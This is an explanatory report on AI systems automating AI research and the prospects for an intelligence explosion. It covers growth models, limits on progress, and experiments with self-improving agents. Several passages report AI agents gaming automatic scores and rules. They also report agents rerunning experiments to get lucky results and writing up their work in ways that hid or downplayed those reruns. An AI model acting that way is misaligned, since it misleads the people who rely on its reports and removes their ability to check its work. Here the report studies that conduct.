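Researchers use the word "taste" for judgment about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. If people still have to supply it, they could become the slow step. For example, if a research team spends half its time choosing experiments and half carrying them out, AI that carried them out instantly would make the team only twice as fast.

Research taste is also hard to teach, because there is plenty of code to train on but much less data showing good research judgment, and finding out whether a choice was good may take a long and expensive experiment. Forethought thinks this could plausibly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

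On the other hand, AI companies can record their own researchers' decisions and build training exercises from them. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Anthropic test in which a recent Claude model usually made better research decisions than people. And AI wouldn't need perfect judgement to be useful, since people could keep making the most important choices.

Taste can also make up for a shortage of chips, because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. In a survey that Forethought reports, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Their median answer was six times. That is a guess by a very small group, but it shows why limits on judgment and chips are hard to separate. A few AI researchers with excellent judgment could make scarce computing power go much further than millions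 with poor judgment, who would waste it. Judgment seems more likely than chips to be a temporary limit, since training may improve it, while more chips have to be manufactured.

### More chips and more money

AI could also help increase the supply of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the methods for building AI. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and more chip factories.

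They put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about 50 percent with software improvements alone, about 75 percent with better chip designs as well, and about 90 percent with all three loops. One reason the estimate rises is that each doubling of chip research has historically led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar. Another is that doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, or more than doubles it if they also improve their own design. Scarce raw materials could weaken that effect, and the estimates don't account for regulation or war.

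The economic loop, in which AI earns the money for more chips, can operate before the whole economy grows. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that the loop is already at work within AI companies. These companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But investors, not customers, have paid for most of their spending, and could stop if expectations fell. Even companies with enough money can't always find a place to put the chips. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

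Several loops can sustain an acceleration together even if none could alone, because their strengths add up. In a hypothetical case where growth accelerates only if the total strength exceeds 1, a software loop with a strength of 0.6 would fade out by itself. If reinvested revenue added 0.5, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector also makes research in others more productive. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads to further tasks quickly enough. That condition is crucial because people who expect bottlenecks think the remaining tasks will be automated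 slowly.

The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If research needs chips and thinking in nearly fixed proportions, and AI makes thinking abundant, the supply of chips will limit progress. Progress will then settle into steady exponential growth as long as the stock keeps growing by the same percentage each year. For that growth to speed up, AI would have to keep raising the growth rate of the chip supply, year after year.

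## How fast the loop can turn and where it stops

Even if chips, data and judgment were plentiful, each cycle of the loop would still take time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) proposed an early model in which that time keeps shrinking, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In Ord's simplified version, doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, so computers become infinitely fast after four years. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay describes a similar speed explosion.

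Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because somebody has to make and test the new machines. The first three doublings still take 24, 12 and six months, but every later one takes three. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast, and their speed then rises sixteenfold a year. The three-month minimum turns singular growth into steady exponential growth.

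Solomonoff's own version also includes money. The cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research, and it falls faster as AI researchers join them. If a year's spending at first buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have together, the equations reach infinity after 4.6 years. If it buys only a hundredth as much, they take 21.5 years, so cutting the budget by 99 percent delays infinity by 17 years. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, and wrote that infinities in science usually show where the equations stop being valid. His critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor.

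### Infinitely many rounds

In the growth equation dA/dt = k·A^p, improvement is continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next one. But AI improves in rounds, and a better training method doesn't improve the AI systems doing the research until a new system has been trained with it. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, by analogy with population growth and the spread of disease.

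The curve changes greatly if gains arrive in rounds rather than continuously. With p = 2, a level of 100 and initial growth of 10 percent a year, continuous growth reaches infinity in year ten. If the gains arrive once a year, the level is only about 613 in year ten. It reaches about 1.6 million in year 15 and keeps accelerating, but it never becomes infinite, because each round adds a finite amount and only finitely many rounds fit into any period, whether each takes a year or a minute.

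Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that it occurs when two conditions hold, and only then:

- The generation times shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps.
- The gains add up to more than any finite amount. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

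If the rounds take a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their times have no finite total. The process therefore fails the Zeno condition and produces no singularity, however large the gains are. In Ord's example, each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth round, 25 months in, it has 620 digits.

A process can also fail the boundlessness condition. If its rounds take 12 months, six months, three months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. But capability still levels off if each percentage gain is half the one before, as in the earlier example.

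Neither condition requires the gains to grow. In another of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, so the rounds shrink very slightly faster than in the first example, and each adds only 1/n to A. A reaches infinity after about 100 years, but if it starts at 1, it has only reached about 70 after 50 years. The first example, which has no singularity, would be far more alarming to live through. Knowing whether growth is singular therefore does little to predict how much would change within a lifetime.

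Generation time is also easy to confuse with doubling time. In the example with yearly rounds, A grows about 41-fold in year 15, a doubling time of just over two months. Doubling times can keep falling towards zero while each round still takes a year, so falling doubling times are evidence of acceleration but not of an approaching singularity.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out how quickly the rounds must shrink to produce a singularity. Suppose each generation of machines takes the same amount of work to design, but faster machines do the work sooner. If generation n is n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 12 months, six, four, three and so on, and no singularity follows. If it is n² times as fast, they take 12 months, three months, 40 days and so on, and infinitely many fit into 20 months. Moravec found that the border between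 these cases lies only just above n. Ord writes the border as n × log n × log(log n), with ever more nested logarithms.

Moravec had already found that a singularity follows even from much weaker assumptions about how knowledge speeds up computers. He thought his original assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. Modest gains in speed are enough for a singularity, but only if they continue forever and a round of improvement has no minimum length.

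### How long a round takes

Different parts of AI development move at very different speeds, so AI has no single generation time. The shortest loop, which Ord says takes seconds, improves the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, takes longer but starts from an existing model. Designing a better pretraining process takes months. Chip factories take years to build, and designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on today's chips, could take decades.

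The fastest loops would probably run out of improvements quickly. An agent could rewrite its own scaffold thousands of times a day, but the model inside would stay the same. Once the scaffold gets nearly everything it can out of that model, further rewriting achieves little until a better model arrives. Post-training probably has a similar but higher limit, so sustained improvement depends on the slower loops.

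Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines one possible limit, the time it takes to train each new model. In early 2025, training a leading model took about three months, and leading models came one to two years apart. A company could shorten training by using some of its efficiency gains to train faster. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time.

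Tom Davidson estimates that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. With retraining it has to double six times, because the extra doubling goes into halving the training time. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20 percent more work. Retraining slows the most explosive scenarios most. If one doubling of software would otherwise be enough to double the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two.

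The delay is longer if full automation arrives suddenly while training runs still take months. In one of Forethought's simple models, capability goes to infinity after 16 months with retraining, compared with five months without it. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs get shorter beforehand or gains that need no retraining turn out to be large.

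Even the slower version reaches infinity only if training time can shrink without limit. Ten halvings would cut a three-month run to about two hours, and by then setting up the run and checking the result might take longer than the training. Ord expects the time to reach a minimum. Training runs had also been getting longer, which Epoch AI says accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It estimated that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense and that the largest models would reach that length around 2027. A company that wanted shorter generations would have to use less computing power per model or spread each run over more chips.

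Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times. That would be useful because a company could be making larger gains with each generation without producing generations any faster.

### Where improvement would stop

Each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time, and there are also limits on how good AI can get. Ord lists several. The first system to improve itself might have some weakness that stops it early. Training data may lack information about skills that people rarely write down. Neural networks may be far from the best way to use computing power, and silicon chips may be far from the best hardware. Energy is also limited, because the solar system has only one star. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and it couldn't reliably predict chaotic systems.

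An intelligence explosion could stop at any of these ceilings, and different explosions could stop at different levels, though people often picture the end as a nearly perfect mind.

Some ceilings may only slow progress. Forethought expects a single slowdown when training data pass the "human-quality ceiling", the best quality developers can get from human experts and existing human work. In many areas the data are already close to that ceiling, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

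*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much room AI has left to improve. It measures this in effective compute, which treats doubling efficiency as equal to doubling computing power.

| Source of improvement | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software | About 10 trillion-fold |
| Chip technology, current methods | About 200-fold |
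| Chip technology, close to the physical limit | About 1 million-fold |
| Chip production, using solar power on Earth | About 300,000-fold |
| Chip production, using all the sun's energy | A further billion-fold |

The physical limit in the third row is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It applies to ordinary computing, but reversible computing might use less energy because it avoids erasing information.

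The software estimate starts from the human brain, which performs roughly 10^24 calculations during a lifetime of learning. Davidson and colleagues assumed that training GPT-6 would take about 10^29. If a calculation is equally useful in both, software could improve 100,000-fold just by learning as efficiently as people do. But people spend little of their lives on focused study, communicate slowly through language, and have brains built under biological constraints. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software without these limits might improve by a further factor of between 10,000 and a trillion.

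The last step is mostly guesswork, and it covers a far larger gain than anyone has measured. Pretraining efficiency improved an estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Some researchers expect a much smaller gain. Ege Erdil and a co-author, for example, doubt that an explosion based on software alone would improve algorithms more than tenfold.

### Four phases of an explosion

Ord thinks generation time may well reach its minimum before capability reaches a ceiling. An explosion would then have four phases. While people do the research, growth is exponential at human speed. As AI takes over, generation time shrinks and the growth rate rises. Once generation time can't shrink any further, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

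This assumes that each round brings the same percentage gain. If each round added only a fixed amount, the third phase would be a straight line. If the percentage gain rose with each round, growth would keep accelerating even if every round took the same time.

Suppose software followed the schedule from the start of this section, with doublings of 24, 12 and six months and then one every three months, until it had improved 10 trillion-fold. Ignoring any slowdown near the limit, the roughly 43 doublings required would take 13 and a half years, compared with 86 years if every doubling took two years. The doublings stop getting faster after the fourth, when software is only 16 times as good as at the start. Nearly all of the improvement comes during the steady exponential phase, so the shortest achievable doubling time may matter more than how long the acceleration lasts.

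### How many years of progress fit into one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates how much progress such an explosion would bring. In its scenario, the explosion begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check its safety. The estimate depends mostly on three assumptions.

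| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns parameter r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress left before software reaches its limit | 6 | 11 | 16 |

A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, when better software and more computing power together raised effective compute about tenfold.

Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up using surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model. A survey of five researchers implied that software progress would become ten times as fast, or 28 times as fast when the researchers estimated each source of improvement separately. The economic model gave a factor of 15. They chose a lower central estimate of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easy improvements.

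The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time and assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. That figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, shortened to six to include improvements made after the main training, then halved because a gain in ability is counted as worth more than the same gain in efficiency. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days. As software approaches its limit, r falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero. In the middle case, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1, the threshold for acceleration, after a sixth of the doublings, so progress accelerates only briefly.

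Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. The table compares their results with a simpler calculation using the same ranges, in which software keeps improving at its initial speed until it reaches the limit.

| Outcome | Constant initial speed | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress within one year | 60% | 57% |
| 3 years within four months | 21% | 41% |
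| 10 years within one year | 10% | 18% |
| 10 years within four months | 0% | 12% |

The chance of fitting three years of overall progress into one depends almost entirely on the initial speed-up. Software is assumed to account for half of recent progress, so it would need to advance six times as fast to achieve that. About 60 percent of the assumed speed-ups are at least that large. The feedback loop speeds up some runs and slows down others, and the effects roughly cancel out over a full year.

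The loop matters much more for the extreme outcomes. Ten years of progress in four months requires software to move 60 times as fast as before, but the highest initial speed-up is 32. Every run that gets there therefore has to accelerate, which requires high returns and a distant limit. Forethought also concludes that progress won't be 30 times as fast over a year without a major change in how AI works, though this follows directly from its assumptions, since no run has more than 16 years of progress available.

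The simulation sets no minimum time between one model and the next. In the middle case, software at first doubles eight times in the three months it takes to train a new model. Each model would therefore have to be about 256 times as good as the last by this measure, unless training were already much shorter. Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the initial speed-up allows for retraining. They also tested a version in which training gets shorter as progress speeds up, and the results hardly changed. A fixed minimum would probably make the most extreme outcomes less likely.

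In another version, where AI gradually speeds up research before it can do all of it, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 percent, mainly because this version starts further from the limit and with higher returns. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers. Their estimates leave out growth in computing power, which would raise them, and pauses for safety or legal checks, which would lower them.

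Every run in the simulation eventually levels off, but more than half include a year with at least three years' worth of progress, about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. An explosion can therefore be very fast even if it has a limit. It also doesn't need to accelerate for long. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress, and society would have a tenth of the time to respond.

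## What happened when AI systems were set to improve AI

Researchers have been trying to use AI systems to improve AI for more than 40 years. The best-known early example is EURISKO, which the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed from the late 1970s. It searched for ideas using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases. It stored the heuristics in the same form as the ideas, so it could rewrite them too. Each heuristic had a score for its worth, which rose when the heuristic led to something valuable.

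In 1981 Lenat used EURISKO to design a fleet for a national tournament of the war game Traveller, and the fleet won. He won again the next year under changed rules. But he ran the program overnight and discarded its bad ideas in the morning, and he gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory. One heuristic earned a high score just by listing itself as a co-discoverer of other successful heuristics. Progress tapered off, and Lenat concluded that such programs needed far more knowledge about the world. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand.

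### Systems that rewrite code

Language models supply much of the knowledge that EURISKO lacked. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind agent that proposed a chip circuit, can work on any program whose results a computer can score. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists two of AlphaEvolve's results from 2025. The agent recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing power worldwide by scheduling jobs better, and it sped up an important kernel (a small program that carries out one kind of calculation on a chip) by 23 percent.

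Google DeepMind reported that the faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Gemini had therefore helped speed up the training of Gemini, but only slightly. On a three-month training run, 1 percent is less than a day, and halving the training time would take 69 such improvements.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. In each round, the system picks an earlier version of the agent from an archive, favoring those with higher scores on coding benchmarks. That version studies a task it failed and rewrites part of its own code, and the new version joins the archive if it still works. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent, quickly at first and then more slowly.

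A likely explanation for the slowdown is that the language model inside the agent never changed. The benchmark's maximum score doesn't explain it, because half of the problems were still unsolved. Parts of the search process also stayed the same, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), so the agent improved more than the system improving it did. Newer models have scored above 80 percent on SWE-bench without this kind of search, although the comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues used only a sample of the problems.

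A higher score may also overstate how much more useful an agent has become. Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' SWE-bench solutions that passed the automatic tests, according to METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates.

Systems from 2026 apply the same method to AI research. AIDE2, from the company Weco, changes the tools and instructions that another agent uses to run experiments. It keeps the changes that score better on separate benchmarks, which makes it harder for a change to succeed by exploiting a single test.

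In Autoresearch, a project by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, an AI agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. In about two days the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together these cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, by about 11 percent. Karpathy said that the improvements were real and that he had missed them, but that they weren't groundbreaking research. Most were adjustments to settings. The agent also changed the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of a training run, and any gain from that would be luck.

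### Low-hanging fruit

Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, explain this pattern with a model of apple picking. Each apple is a possible improvement to an algorithm. People can reach the whole tree, but slowly. An agent is cheaper and faster, but can reach only the lower branches. The number of apples left on the tree, as a share of the original number, is

s·e^(−h·H − a·A) + (1 − s)·e^(−h·H)

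Here s is the share of the apples within the agent's reach, H and A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick, so spending on agents doesn't affect it.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, and the agent can reach 30 of them and finds those ten times as fast per dollar as people do.

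| Money spent | Apples picked by the agent alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 19 | 10 |
| $5,000 | 28 | 22 |
| $10,000 | 30 | 39 |
| $20,000 | 30 | 63 |

(The table sets h at 0.05 and a at 0.5 for every $1,000.)

The agent picks far more apples than people at first, but a second $10,000 spent on it adds almost none. The best plan is to spend about $2,700 on the agent and the rest on people. With a $10,000 budget, that gets 46 apples, more than either could pick alone.

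The apple model differs from the models based on Jones's equation, which describe all past progress with one number, A, whether an improvement came from a deep idea or a small adjustment. In the apple model that difference matters a great deal, because an agent that has already picked the low apples is much less useful on the same tree. One agent might do a week's worth of a skilled person's work, but running it again wouldn't give a second week. Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of how far agents could get in March 2026 range from about a week to about a month of professional effort.

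In the model, progress jumps each time a more capable agent arrives, then returns to the human pace. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother, because companies release AI models often and people use AI in their own work too. They also acknowledge that human discoveries can create new easy improvements, which the model doesn't include. For example, a new AI model design comes with many settings that an agent can tune.

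The NanoGPT speedrun shows the difference between hard-to-find and easy-to-find improvements. In this public contest, entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. In October 2024 a contributor invented Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Muon cut the training time by 21 percent, and developers of much larger models have adopted it. Two of the early AI contributions applied standard programming techniques and brought gains of about 1.2 and 0.9 percent.

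### What extra spending buys

Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that relatively few tasks cost more for an agent to do than for a person; an agent can usually do a task cheaply or not at all. If so, the returns on spending more should shrink faster for agents than for people.

METR (2026) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun with a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget, but less on a larger one. In the apple example, the horizon is just under $7,000.

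To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the contest's most prolific contributors and had a language model judge how much work each past improvement had taken. Both methods gave an estimate of roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1 percent gain. METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve on a March 2026 record training time of about 86 seconds. The budget covered the use of the model and the chips for its experiments.

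The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured the results again, because the models had only picked out lucky runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did improve the program, by about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1 percent. Based on METR's estimate of human costs, people could have improved it by about 4 percent with the same $10,000.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup used the chips inefficiently. The estimate for people leaves out their computing costs and probably undercounts the time they spent thinking about ideas. The expenditure horizon also depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

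| Assumed human cost of a 1 percent gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The exact horizon therefore means little, but the shape of the curves is more informative. The older models stopped improving early. The newer ones kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling of spending bringing roughly the same gain. Returns therefore decline steeply, but without a hard ceiling. A gain that first costs another $1,000 later costs another $2,000 and then another $4,000.

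People working on the same program didn't slow down in this way. Each 1 percent gain took them about the same amount of work as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, this means that β was close to zero over that range, though METR doubts that this would last. The agents therefore slowed down while the program still had improvements left to find. The contest's maintainer described most of the agents' changes as "fiddling with knobs", while people more often found changes to the model's design that could also help elsewhere.

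The agents also exploited the rules, for example by stopping training as soon as the model reached the target accuracy, which can happen by luck. The maintainer would have accepted about 60 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's speed gain and about half of GPT-5.5's. An agent that can easily test hundreds of ideas against an automatic score also has hundreds of chances to find a flaw in that score, as EURISKO's heuristic did.

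### Research that takes judgment

A speedrun starts with a working program and a clear target. In October 2026, Epoch AI set a harder task by asking models to invent a new method for the later stages of training. It compared their results with SDPO, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of chip time to try to match SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

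Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal training times, the part that followed the rules achieved 15 percent. It also seemed to copy methods that the model already knew. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and records of their reasoning show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted its reruns. A company using such agents would have to check all their work, which would take up much of the time the agents saved.

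Lack of ideas was only part of the problem. The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably learned about SDPO in training, but they still didn't match it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several failed experiments. This task also had a numerical score, so a score alone doesn't guarantee fast gains. The chip time each attempt takes probably also matters. One NanoGPT run takes less than 12 minutes of chip time in total, which makes it practical to try hundreds of small changes, while a new training method can take far more before anyone knows that the idea is weak.

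Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without giving them a score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional money for chips. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions. They gave one 2 points out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both.

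The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed directions much like the ones the authors had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated the failures as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviews pointed out many of the problems the authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, so more money probably wouldn't have helped.

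Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question, especially when they know a machine wrote the alternative. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Their results look worse than those of AI Scientist-v2, which in 2025 got one of three papers past the reviewers of a conference workshop. But ordinary peer review is a weaker test. When a leading AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again.

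Other work supports this. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Liu and colleagues report that models sometimes make their answers worse when they revise them without reliable outside evidence. An agent can make up for poor judgment if testing quickly exposes its bad ideas, but in open-ended research it has to recognize them itself.

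### What a fixed model cannot show

Most of these experiments kept the agent's underlying model fixed, so they cover only one round of a larger loop in which agents' discoveries are used to train a better model. Progress could level off within every round and still accelerate from one round to the next.

In Cunningham and Shetty's version of this loop, the robot eats the apples it picks and grows taller. If each centimeter of height lets it reach two more apples, and each apple adds 0.6 centimeters, then one extra centimeter leads to another 1.2, then 1.44, and the robot grows by more each time. If each apple adds only 0.4 centimeters, the next gains are 0.8 and 0.64, and the robot stops after growing five centimeters in all.

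How far a self-improving AI gets depends on how many improvements are just beyond its current ability. It might stall just before many more come within its ability, or make those improvements quickly and then stall. The number of improvements it has already made doesn't show which will happen.

Newer models have performed better. On NanoGPT, Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, while Claude Opus 4.1 had found none. In its November evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

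Newer models also help people make faster progress. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up a program for training models. The people with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

None of this shows that the agents' own discoveries made the newer models better, because those models also benefited from human ideas, more chips and better data. The gains agents found on NanoGPT were small by comparison. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a rate within the range of estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected, ordinary progress brings a 1.5 percent gain about every five days. But NanoGPT is one small program that people had already improved for two years, and an AI company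 has many other programs where agents could look for improvements.

Some systems already retrain their model as they work. TTT-Discover, from January 2026, trains its model on the problem it is trying to solve, and Cunningham and Shetty report that it beat the best human versions of one kernel by more than 15 percent. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* used SDPO to train a small model on the results of its own experiments on Karpathy's autoresearch task. The model's score leveled off over 495 training steps. Retraining therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a plateau, but this model practiced only one task. It was also improving a different, smaller model, so its discoveries did not make it a better researcher in the next round.

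In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page report on the models doesn't mention this contribution. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the work, the project doesn't show whether an AI can train a better AI researcher than itself, because Luna is the smaller model.

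## Whether AI development has sped up

Tests of single agents can't show whether a whole company is improving its models faster than before, so METR studied Anthropic from the inside from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, reports that most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

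METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

### The benchmark evidence

That public part relies mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

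Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the wider comparison misleading. There isn't enough public data to tell which explanation is right.

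The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from released models alone, one can argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and that the underlying pace didn't change. A lasting change looks more likely when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR dated these models from the day most employees could use them, which makes sense because a model can help with research long before its release. However, Anthropic's progress was relatively slow just before late 2025, and a slow starting period makes later progress look faster.

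On Epoch AI's index, a tenfold increase in effective compute has corresponded to a gain of about 15 points, whatever the starting level, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth in effective compute. A doubled rate on the index means faster exponential growth, but growth is accelerating only if the line keeps getting steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares fits to the data, including straight lines with a sudden change of slope and curves that bend upward continuously. With only a year of data since October 2025, these two are hard to tell apart.

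### The speed-up of 2024

AI progress sped up before AI did much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with a shift toward reinforcement learning and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

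A doubling of the pace of AI development isn't in itself evidence of a feedback loop, because a new training method can have the same effect. METR also compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that was already fast by historical standards.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that leading models can complete, shows a similar change. At first it doubled about every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the doubling time for newer models at about three and a half months. The more recent figure is about four months, or an eightfold increase a year.

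*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

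The time-horizon trend changed pace once, around 2024, and has not clearly accelerated since. Anthropic illustrates the trend with three of its own models. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. The time horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second.

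Three models are too few to show a slowdown, though, and the latest figures are rough. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR's older test set had few tasks that long. That much noise could easily hide an acceleration that began in late 2025.

### Faster researchers

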